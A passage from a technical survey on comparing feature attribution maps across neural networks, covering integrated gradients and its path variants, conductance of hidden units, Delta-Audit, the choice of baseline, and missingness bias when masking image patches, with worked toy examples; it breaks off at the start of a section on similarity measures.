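In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

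$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. By completeness, the exact scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so a gap between the computed total and this value shows that more points are needed. In the example above, the exact score is 1, while 20 points give 0.9 and 100 points give 0.98. Anyone comparing two networks should check both, because a numerical error in one map would look like a difference between the networks.

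For A and B, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) keeps $x_1$ at twice $x_2$. On this path, A's gradient is (1, 1) and B's is (0, 3), so their maps are (2, 1) and (0, 3). Gradient times input gives the same maps because neither gradient changes along the path. The maps differ even though A and B have equal outputs at every point on the path.

### Networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. A method has implementation invariance if it always gives such networks the same map. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses only the gradients of the network's output with respect to its input.

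DeepLIFT, another method with a baseline, does not. It passes scores backwards using ratios of finite changes: how far a unit's output has moved from its baseline value, divided by how far its total input has moved. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on two equivalent networks:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big)$$

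At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), $f$ and $g$ both output 1 and have the same integrated gradients map, (1.5, −0.5). DeepLIFT uses the ratio of a unit's change in output to its change in input. In the last unit of $f$, the input rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. In the last unit of $g$, both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The DeepLIFT maps are therefore (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$.

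*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that scores without this property may carry information about the architecture. If DeepLIFT maps differ between a convolutional network and a transformer, part of the difference could come from how each network divides its computation into layers. Sundararajan and colleagues say layer-wise relevance propagation has the same problem, but this depends on the version. The ε-rule matches gradient times input on relu networks, so it gives $f$ and $g$ the same map.

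Equivalence has to hold for all inputs, including unnatural ones. Two networks could give the same output on every real photograph and still have different integrated gradients maps, because the path runs through darkened photographs and the gradients measure how the output responds to changes in single pixels.

### Subtracting one map from the other

Differentiation and integration are both linear. With one baseline and one fixed path, therefore,

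$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f_B - f_A) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \left( \frac{\partial f_B}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f_A}{\partial x_i} \right) d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i(f_B) - \mathrm{IG}_i(f_A)$$

where the gradients are taken at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue for linearity on the ground that attribution forces a linear description onto a function, and should preserve any linear structure already there.

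At (2, 1), the difference map for B minus A is (0, 3) − (2, 1) = (−2, 2). It sums to zero because the outputs agree. At (3, 2), A outputs 5 and B outputs 6. The maps are (3, 2) and (0, 6), and the difference is (−3, 4), which sums to 1, the gap between the outputs. Compared with A, B attributes 4 more to $x_2$ and 3 less to $x_1$.

Anyone with both raw maps could work this out, but it is usually hard to see in two separate heatmaps. Rescaling each map at (3, 2) to sum to 1 gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 1). The differences between maps rescaled this way always sum to zero, whether or not the networks' outputs agree. Large scores that both networks share can also make a small difference hard to see. If a wheel scores 10 in both networks and a copyright tag scores 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other, the heatmaps look nearly the same, while the difference map contains only the tag.

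A zero in a difference map may mean either that both networks depend on the input feature equally or that neither depends on it, so the separate maps are still needed.

The two outputs must be on comparable scales before subtraction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of additive attribution methods, treats the logit of one class as the quantity to explain, but logits from different networks have no common unit. If the second network were A with its output doubled, the difference map would be (2, 1), as if the second network relied more on both inputs.

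One remedy is to divide each network's output by a constant, such as its standard deviation over a shared set of images. The constants factor out of the integrals, so the difference map is still the attribution map of a single function, $f_B/c_B - f_A/c_A$. This is not true if each map is divided by its own total, because the divisor then changes from input to input.

Both networks' probabilities are on the same scale, from 0 to 1. A confident network's map fades under plain gradients but not under integrated gradients, because the integrated gradients scores must add up to the rise in probability along the path from a black image to the input. However, a network with larger logits may complete most of that rise while the image is still nearly black, in which case its map mainly reflects gradients on very dark images.

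The attributions in a difference map sum to the gap between the two networks' outputs at the input minus the gap at the baseline. If B's output were 1 higher everywhere, the map would be unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. If both networks scored near zero there, the gap at the baseline would be small.

### How the path affects the difference

The straight line is one of many possible paths. For a general path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, the score is

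$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The scores from every such path are complete and implementation invariant. The table lists four choices for A and B, including the Shapley value, which averages over every order of changing the input features one at a time.

| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) | Map for A | Map for B | B minus A |
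|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Shapley value | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

A's inputs do not interact, so its map is the same in every row. B needs both inputs at once, and the path determines which one gets the credit. Even the sign of the difference for $x_1$ depends on the path.

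Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line partly because it is the only path that always treats symmetric inputs alike. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values at both ends of the path, they receive equal scores. This does not settle how to score B, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (2, 1), because its symmetric inputs have different values there. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring integrated gradients or the Shapley value for such a function "seems somewhat subjective".

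### Paths that adapt to the network

Linearity holds in each row of the table because both networks' gradients are integrated along the same path. Several newer methods instead aim to remove noise from the maps by fitting the path to each network.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Guided IG) that the straight path passes through regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. These gradients often point in similar directions along the path, so they accumulate. At each step, Guided IG takes the pixels that have not reached their values in the input image and moves only those with the smallest absolute gradients, typically the lowest 10%, towards those values.

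Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this with paths that return to their starting image, for which they argue that every pixel's true score is zero. The squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower with Guided IG than with integrated gradients. For an Inception network on ImageNet, high scores from Guided IG also matched objects outlined by people better, with an area under the curve of 0.712 against 0.655. But for a network for diabetic eye disease, the area fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to meet the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863. Agreement with human outlines is a doubtful guide for comparing networks, because a network that relies on a copyright tag should have high scores outside the object.

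Guided IG can also give two almost identical networks opposite maps. For example, $P(x) = B(x) + 0.01x_1$ and $Q(x) = B(x) + 0.01x_2$ output 3.02 and 3.01 at (2, 1). Software usually sets relu's slope at zero to 0, so their gradients at the baseline are (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Guided IG therefore moves $x_2$ first for P and $x_1$ first for Q.

| | Map for P | Map for Q | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
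| Integrated gradients | (0.02, 3) | (0, 3.01) | (−0.02, 0.01) |
| Guided IG | (3.02, 0) | (0, 3.01) | (−3.02, 3.01) |

The function $Q - P$ is $0.01x_2 - 0.01x_1$, and its map is (−0.02, 0.01) on any path, so nearly all of the difference between the Guided IG maps comes from the paths. This is a delicate case because the baseline is exactly at a kink in B, but the same thing can happen wherever a small change in the gradients reorders the pixels. Using one network's path for both restores linearity.

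*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) also adapts the baseline. The method picks a reference image from another class, then changes the explained image step by step to bring the response of the network's second-to-last layer closer to its response to the reference. The successive images form the path, and the last one is the baseline.

Zhuo and Ge argue that this path moves quickly out of the region where the class score is flat. They also argue that the baseline highlights what distinguishes the two classes, including black pixels that would score zero with a black baseline. On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.656 on an insertion test, compared with 0.476 for integrated gradients and 0.545 for Guided IG. On deletion, where lower is better, IG² scored 0.115 and a straight path from real images of other classes scored 0.116, so the better baseline may explain most of the improvement on that test.

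With IG², each network has its own baseline, so the difference between two maps need not add up to the difference between the outputs, even if both networks score zero on a black image. Zhuo and Ge prove completeness and implementation invariance but do not list linearity among the method's properties. Their version of invariance also requires the networks to match at the second-to-last layer, which guides the path, so two networks with the same outputs can have different maps if that layer differs.

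*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes SAMP, which looks for the path whose scores have the highest variance, so that a few input features receive most of the credit. For example, scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have a higher variance than (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Trying every path is impossible, so SAMP repeatedly changes the pixels with the largest product of gradient and remaining change. A limit on the size of each step keeps the sum of the scores close to the total change in the network's output.

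On 100 ImageNet images, integrated gradients scored 0.197 on deletion and 0.725 on insertion. The full version of SAMP improved these scores to 0.145 and 1.116. However, SAMP's search resembles these tests, since it also adds or removes pixels in order of their effect. A path that only added pixels did best on insertion, and one that only removed them did best on deletion.

For B at (2, 1), the maps (0, 3) and (3, 0) have the same variance, so the principle does not determine which to use. It also makes every network's map as concentrated as possible, which is unhelpful for judging whether one network uses more of the image than another.

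### Conductance of hidden units

Integrated gradients gives B and its variant with different hidden units the same map. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend the method to hidden units with a quantity they call conductance. The chain rule splits each input feature's score into the parts that pass through each unit $h_j$ of a layer:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

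Summing over the input features gives the unit's total conductance, and the totals for a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. When the output is a weighted sum of the units, a unit's total is its weight times its change in activation. At (2, 1), the totals are 2 and 1 for A's hidden units and $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $-3 \times 1 = -3$ for B's.

| Score in B | Through the first unit | Through the second unit | Total |
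|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The first row shows a cancellation that is not visible in B's output map. In the variant of B, the hidden units contribute 3 and 0, and $x_1$ has no effect through either unit. Conductance therefore distinguishes B from its variant, even though they have the same output map.

It does not solve the problem of matching units. Rotating A's hidden layer by 45 degrees, and adjusting the output weights to compensate, changes the contributions from (2, 1) to (3, 0). Contributions can be subtracted unit by unit when two networks share their early layers, as when someone fine-tunes only the later ones. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) writes the network as $G(H(x))$, where $H$ is the part up to the hidden layer. The total conductance is then a path score for $G$:

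$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Two networks with the same $H$ follow the same path through the hidden layer, so linearity holds. If $H$ differs, so does the path.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they removed filters in order of conductance. The predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 removals. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, an earlier measure, the class changed for only 5 of the images. Conductance correlated at 0.79 with the drop in the class score when they removed a single filter. The product of gradient and activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, but they argue that removing one filter at a time favours that measure.

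Their software was too slow for more images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that the path formula gives the same totals using standard gradient operations. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applied the formula to language models that rank documents for a search query.

### Delta-Audit and updates to small models

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) uses difference maps to check what changes when model B replaces model A. It defines the map as $\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x)$ but computes $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ by occlusion, setting one input feature at a time to its average in the training data. Both $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ explain the class that B predicts.

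One of their main quality measures is the delta conservation error, the average of $\left|\sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) - \Delta f(x)\right|$, where $\Delta f$ is the difference between the outputs. For A and B at (2, 1), the outputs are equal but the occlusion maps differ by (1, 2), so the error is 3 with occlusion, and it is 0 with integrated gradients. Another measure, behaviour–attribution coupling, is the correlation across inputs between the total size of the difference map and the size of the output difference. Other measures cover how concentrated the changes are, whether the models share their top ten input features, and how stable the map is under noise.

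Hemmat and Fatemi tested three changes to each of five kinds of model, none of them a neural network, on three small datasets, for a total of 45 settings. The datasets have 13 to 64 input features and at most 1,797 examples each.

| Kind of model | Size of difference map | Conservation error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
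| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that structural changes produce large maps that follow the change in output, while cosmetic changes produce almost none. Switching a support vector machine's kernel (the function it uses to compare examples) gave a coupling of 0.998 on breast cancer data. Five cosmetic changes gave an error of zero and identical top-ten lists.

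The cosmetic cases are a weak test because the paired models are effectively the same function. For example, one pair of nearest-neighbour models differs only in the algorithm that searches for the neighbours. Coupling can also be high when almost nothing changes, because correlation does not depend on the size of the changes. One of the highest values, 0.956 on the wine data, comes from a change of setting that Hemmat and Fatemi class as cosmetic.

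The sizes in the table are not comparable across rows because the models' outputs are on different scales. The outputs of random forests and nearest-neighbour models are converted from probabilities to log-odds, which become extreme when a probability is close to 0 or 1. The other models use their own decision scores. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models also have the largest difference maps, and some of that contrast may come from the output scale.

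A high conservation error can also have two causes, interactions between input features and a gap between the models at the baseline. Hemmat and Fatemi treat it as a sign of interactions, but the measure does not account for the gap. Occlusion is complete for logistic regression because its decision score is linear, so that model's error of 0.53 must come from the gap. Hemmat and Fatemi advise switching to a path method such as integrated gradients when the error is high. However, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that integrated gradients needs gradients, so it does not apply to tree ensembles such as random forests, which had the highest errors.

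The definition of the map and the use of one class for both models carry over to deep networks, but the numerical results and the suggested thresholds for a safe update do not. Hiding one of 13 measurements can change a prediction substantially, but hiding one of 50,000 pixels rarely does. Hemmat and Fatemi also fixed the random seed and did not measure how much the maps change when the same model is trained again. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that linear, tree and neural models with the same predictions often had different attributions, and it reports a variance of 34.4% among neural networks themselves that its theory does not explain. A large difference map for a deep network might therefore reflect ordinary variation between training runs instead of the update.

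## How the choice of baseline changes the comparison

Integrated gradients compares an input with a baseline, and occlusion compares it with copies in which neutral values replace some of its parts. Both methods need a way to represent a missing input feature. Every pixel in an image must have a value, so researchers fill the missing parts with black, grey, blur or noise. If two networks respond differently to the same fill, their maps will differ for that reason too.

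A network's integrated gradients scores add up to its output at the input $x$ minus its output at the baseline $x'$, a property called completeness. If two networks $A$ and $B$ have equal outputs at $x$ but $f_A(x')$ and $f_B(x')$ differ, the scores in their maps add up to different totals.

Networks A and B both output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 3 at the input (2, 1), so the scores in each map sum to 3. A's map is (2, 1) and B's is (0, 3). If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, A outputs 1 there and B still outputs 0. Only $x_1$ changes along the path from this baseline to the input, so $x_2$ scores zero in both maps. A's output rises from 1 to 3, which gives the map (2, 0). B's output rises from 0 to 3 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which gives (3, 0). Changing the baseline alone moves B's whole score from $x_2$ to $x_1$.

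Both pairs of maps are correct. The maps with baseline (0, 0) show the effect of adding both inputs, while those with baseline (0, 1) show only the effect of adding the first, because the second is already present.

Some methods have a baseline that users never choose. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) point out that gradient times input and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation implicitly measure against zero. They trained a network on data from a known formula, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, in which $X_2$ averages 2. On average, $X_2$ contributes about 2 when measured against zero but about 0 when measured against its own mean, so an input feature can look important with one baseline and irrelevant with another.

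The image that a zero baseline represents also depends on preprocessing. An all-zero input is a black image for a network that receives raw pixel values, but an image of the average colour for a network whose preprocessing subtracts that average. To give both networks the same baseline, researchers should define it as an image and pass it through each network's own preprocessing.

### What the common baselines assume

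With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero because they match the baseline. If one network recognises a black cat by its fur and another by its eyes, the fur scores zero in both maps, which hides much of the difference between the networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. Averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline at least allows every pixel to have a nonzero score.

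The mean baseline sets each pixel to its average over a collection of images, which for ImageNet is close to a uniform grey. It treats average values as uninformative, so an input feature at its average scores zero. If the average input to A and B is (1, 1), their maps at (2, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 0). B's map is all zeros because B already outputs 3 at the baseline. Networks trained on different collections also have different means, so a comparison must use the same mean for both.

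A blurred baseline removes edges and texture but keeps broad areas of colour. It therefore treats a network that relies on texture differently from one that relies on colour, because the baseline still contains much of the evidence the second network uses. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that they could still roughly tell the label of a fully blurred image by eye.

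A random baseline looks meaningless to people, but a network may still favour some class when given one. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline should be neutral for the network, whatever it looks like to a person. Random baselines also add chance variation to the attribution maps, and using the same noise images for both networks prevents some of it from looking like a difference between them.

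Researchers can also compute a map with each of many training images as the baseline and average the maps, rather than averaging the images first. The result usually differs from a map with the mean baseline. For example, the inputs (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) have the mean (1, 1). Averaging the four maps gives (1, 0) for A, the same as the mean baseline, but (1, 0.5) for B, where the mean baseline gives (0, 0). This approach avoids relying on one arbitrary image, but it takes many times more computation. It treats the networks alike only if both use the same set of images.

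A search can find a model-specific baseline for each network, as IG² does. This can make the baselines equally neutral for their networks, but the maps then measure changes from different images.

### The same image or the same output

Using the same baseline image for both networks isolates the difference between them, because both maps then describe the same change in the input. With a fixed path, the difference between the maps is the attribution map of $f_B - f_A$. With separate baselines, part of the difference between the maps comes from the baselines.

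The argument for matching outputs is that two networks may respond differently to the same baseline image. Suppose one network gives a black image a probability of 0.02 for "bat" and another gives it 0.60, perhaps because the second network's training photographs of bats were taken at night. If both give a photograph of a bat 0.95, the attributions in the first network's map add up to 0.93 and those in the second's add up to 0.35. The second map omits the evidence from darkness because that evidence is already included in the baseline score. Using baselines to which both networks give the same probability would make the totals equal.

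In their guidelines, Morasso and colleagues favour a baseline matched on output. They say that the best baseline for a two-class network is the point closest to the input among those that lie both within the range of the training data and on the network's decision boundary, where the network gives each class a probability of 0.5.

Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, looks for such points as follows:

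1. Start from an example and compute the network's probability for class 1.
2. Pick a random training example of the class that the network currently considers less likely.
3. Move towards it by a fraction of the distance that depends on how far the probability is from 0.5.
4. Repeat until the probability is close enough to 0.5.

Shrinking the steps over time helps keep the search from looping. The user runs many searches and picks the boundary point nearest to the input. The proofs show that a boundary point exists between any two examples that the network puts in opposite classes, and that the search stops only at the boundary. They do not show that the search always reaches it, and steps that shrink too quickly could prevent it from doing so.

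Morasso and colleagues tested the search on four synthetic datasets: two with two input features, one with three, and one of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 input features, of which 53 were informative. In the two-feature cases, the points matched the boundary from SplineCAM, a method that computes it exactly in two dimensions. For the other datasets, they used DeepView, which projects the data onto a plane. DeepView is less reliable, and it misplaced the boundary in one of the two-feature cases.

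In their examples, integrated gradients gave only positive scores with the nearest boundary point and a mixture of signs with a more distant baseline. They treat this as a sign of reliable attribution, but it largely follows from the geometry. The shortest line from the boundary to the input runs along the gradient at the boundary, so each input feature's change there has the same sign as its gradient, and their product cannot be negative. For a linear network with weights $w_i$ and boundary value $c$, the score is

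$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \big(f(x) - c\big)\, \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Squaring the weights removes their signs, which is a serious drawback when comparing networks. Each input would get half of the total in both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, although raising $x_2$ raises the first output and lowers the second. With a zero baseline, the networks' maps at (2, 1) are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which show the difference. Morasso and colleagues also recommend examining the average gradients separately, and these would show it too.

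In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) score human concepts such as "red" instead of pixels, and the same squaring occurs. They represent a concept as a direction $v$ of length 1 in a hidden layer. For the last layer of a two-class network and a baseline with probability 0.5, the concept's score is the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and the output weights, multiplied by the difference between the input's probability and 0.5. They also tried black and white images and baselines that remove the concept from the layer's activations, and they expect the best choice to vary with the application.

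Matching the outputs does not determine which map to use. Suppose A and B each assign an input to class 1 if their output is above 1.5. At (2, 1), the attributions in every map in this table sum to 1.5.

| Baseline for A | Baseline for B | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25, 0.25), nearest for A | (2, 0.5), nearest for B | (0.75, 0.75) | (0, 1.5) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) |
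| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

In the top row, B's score for $x_1$ must be zero because B's baseline has the same value of $x_1$ as the input. In the other two rows, the networks have the same baseline image and the same baseline output, but their maps differ in one row and are identical in the other.

A shared image is the better default for comparing networks because it keeps the difference map interpretable. Researchers should report both networks' outputs at that image and prefer one where both are close to neutral. A comparison with matched outputs is a useful second check. If it uses a random search like that of Morasso and colleagues, two identical copies of a network could get different baselines and so different maps, which means the search needs repeating. The guidelines give little evidence on this question because they do not compare networks and, as noted in their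 limitations section, cover only integrated gradients and synthetic data.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed SAMP, take the baseline as given and attribute the ambiguity of path methods to the choice of path. For B, changing the path can have exactly the same effect as changing the baseline. A path that starts at (0, 0) and changes $x_2$ first passes through (0, 1) without changing B's output, so the map is (3, 0), the same as with (0, 1) as the baseline. For A, changing $x_2$ first gives $x_2$ a score of 1, so the two maps differ. Varying both the path and the baseline is therefore worthwhile.

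### How masking misleads a network

When a method hides part of an image, the masked image may look unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the mask itself. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

One study compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. It removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from the images, painting them black for the ResNet. When half the squares were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, the ResNet labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

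The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient squares were blacked out first, so the loss of important evidence cannot be the main reason for the changes. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Filling the squares with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it, and some of the information meant to be hidden stayed visible.

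A vision transformer allows parts of an image to be removed without a replacement colour. It turns each square of the image into a list of numbers called a token and adds information about the square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so software can delete the tokens for hidden squares and pass on the rest. With this method, ViT-S kept most of its predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually close to the original.

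This comparison changes both the network and the method of removing squares, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black squares. It still had much less bias than the ResNet, but more than it had with dropped tokens. Both the architecture and the removal method therefore contribute to the difference.

Dropping tokens might also produce inputs unlike those in training. To check this, both networks were retrained with half the squares removed at random. This changed the ResNet's behaviour considerably but hardly changed the transformer's, which suggests that the original transformer already coped well with missing tokens.

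### False differences between architectures

Missingness bias can make two networks look different even if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose an image has ten patches, and hiding the information in one of them lowers each network's score by 0.3, while the other nine don't matter to either network. If blacking out any patch lowers the ResNet's score by a further 0.1, its map has 0.4 on the important patch and 0.1 on each of the others. If dropping the transformer's tokens adds no such penalty, its map has 0.3 on the important patch and zero elsewhere. The important patch then gets 31% of the ResNet's total score and 100% of the transformer's, which makes the ResNet appear to rely heavily on the background.

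Jain and colleagues measured how the fill colour affects LIME, which scores patches by hiding random combinations of them. They computed each explanation with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches across all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed only slightly more than random explanations did. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its hidden patches were dropped as tokens and not filled with a colour, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanations are accurate.

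Their other test, effectively a cross-test with a random control, is more informative. They used explanations from four sources to find the highest-scoring patches, removed those patches, and counted how many predictions stayed the same.

| Source of the explanation | Effect on the ResNet's predictions | Effect on the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | About the same as random | Strongest |
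| Same architecture, different seed | About the same as random | Second strongest |
| The other architecture | About the same as random | Small |
| Random | Rapid change | Small |

Random patches change the ResNet's predictions as fast as patches chosen by either network's explanations, so the test reveals almost nothing about which patches the ResNet uses. Without the random row, the results could look like an asymmetry in what the networks have learned, because the ResNet's explanations have little effect on the transformer's predictions.

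After the ResNet was retrained with missing patches, its own explanations did better than the others. Retraining therefore fixes the test, but it produces a new network that may rely on different evidence from the original. It also takes a lot of computation if a comparison includes many networks.

Researchers comparing a transformer with a ResNet have to choose between removing patches the same way in both networks and using the best available method for each. Replacing patches with black squares in both networks keeps the intervention the same but distorts the ResNet's predictions more. Dropping tokens in the transformer alone reduces the distortion there, but the removal methods then differ. Running both versions, each with random masks as a control, shows how much of the apparent difference between the networks comes from the removal method.

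### Token removal in networks of the same architecture

Comparing several transformers avoids this choice, because all of them can drop tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compares three ViT-B/16 networks this way. One learned from labels. The other two first learned without labels, one through DINO, which trains a student network to follow a teacher network, and the other through MAE, which trains a network to reconstruct missing parts of images.

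For each image, Kang and colleagues dropped each of the 196 tokens in turn and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct class. They divided the average influence of tokens outside the box around the object by the average inside it. A value above 1 means the outside tokens matter more. They also calculated the ratio of the highest influence outside to the highest inside. All three networks correctly classified every image in the top three rows of the table. The agreement figures come from a separate set of 4,375 images.

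| | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average influence, outside ÷ inside | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Highest influence, outside ÷ inside | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Probability lost after masking the 20 most influential tokens | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with a noise test on whether the average ratio exceeds 1 | 59.5% | 79.5% | 65.8% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the training method affects how much a network relies on an object's surroundings, and that DINO relies on them least. The architecture and removal method are the same for every network, so neither can explain the gap between DINO and the others. But MAE was trained on images with missing patches, which may be why masking affects it so little. Its ratios therefore compare smaller effects, so a small error in either number can change them more.

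The noise test added random noise to the pixels inside or outside the object instead of dropping tokens. The two tests disagreed for 20% to 40% of the images, depending on the network. They agreed more often for DINO, but its maps are not necessarily more reliable. If most of DINO's ratios are well below 1 in both tests, the tests will often agree by chance.

Kang and colleagues describe token removal as robust to missingness bias. They rely mainly on earlier work by Jain and colleagues, and their own demonstration is eight masked images that the transformers still classify correctly but a ResNet-50 does not. Dropping a single token also leaves its neighbours in place, so a patch can score low if a neighbouring patch contains the same evidence.

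### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that dependence on the baseline is not a fault in itself, because different baselines answer different questions. It becomes one when researchers don't state their baseline or present the resulting map as the only correct one. The survey proposes a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution:

1. the model and the explained quantity
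2. what counts as an input feature, and any processing of the map for display
3. the baseline, or the set of baselines and the number of samples
4. how the method represents missing input features
5. the path or sampling strategy
6. which formal properties, such as completeness, the method has
7. the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the numerical error
8. whether the map changes when random weights or labels replace the real ones
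9. at least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

The checklist is for explaining one model at a time. A comparison needs the same details for both networks, plus each network's output at the baseline, whether both used the same baseline image, and whether the software removed input features in the same way for both. The survey does not test whether following the checklist makes results easier to reproduce, but most items take only a sentence to report.

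### Testing whether a conclusion depends on the baseline

Reporting the baseline lets readers repeat a comparison but does not show whether another baseline would reverse it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, an earlier study by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found that zero and mean baselines can give most input features opposite signs, even for the same network and input. A sensitivity test checks how far this affects the conclusion:

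1. Write down the claim in advance, such as "network B gives the background a larger share of its score than network A does".
2. Choose several baselines with different weaknesses, such as black, white, blurred and averaged ones.
3. Compute both networks' maps with each baseline, and check that the scores add up to the correct totals.
4. Check the claim separately for each baseline, over all the test images.
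5. Report how often the claim holds, and name any baseline that reverses it.

The table shows the results of the test for A and B at (2, 1). The blurred baseline replaces both inputs with their average.

| Baseline | Outputs of A and B at the baseline | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Second input present, (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
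| Mean, (1, 1) | 2 and 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blurred, (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 4.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) |
| Averaged over four inputs | 2 and 1.5 on average | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |

Judged by the absolute values of the scores, whether $x_1$ matters more to A than to B depends on the baseline. A's score is larger for three baselines, equal to B's for one, and smaller for (0, 1). For $x_2$, B's score is larger for three baselines and equal to A's for the other two. In both ties, $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline as in the input, so its score must be zero for both networks, and these baselines can't be used to test whether $x_2$ matters more to B.

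Even the second claim does not hold for every baseline. With (0, 3), the maps are (2, −2) for A and (4.5, −1.5) for B, so the score of $x_2$ is larger in absolute value in A. The result of a sensitivity test therefore applies only to the baselines tested, and these should cover every plausible meaning of absence for the data.

Jiang and colleagues ran their experiments with both blur and zeros as the fill. The direction of the asymmetry between VGG19 and ConvNeXt-T was the same with both, but the claim that Swin-T needs larger sets of patches than ResNet50 held with only one.

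## Scoring how similar two maps are

A person can judge by eye whether two heatmaps of one image match, but a comparison over thousands of images needs a similarity score for each pair of maps. Several measures are commonly used, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same pair.

### Five measures

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the scores that two maps give to input feature $i$. Cosine similarity, which Song and colleagues used to predict transfer, is

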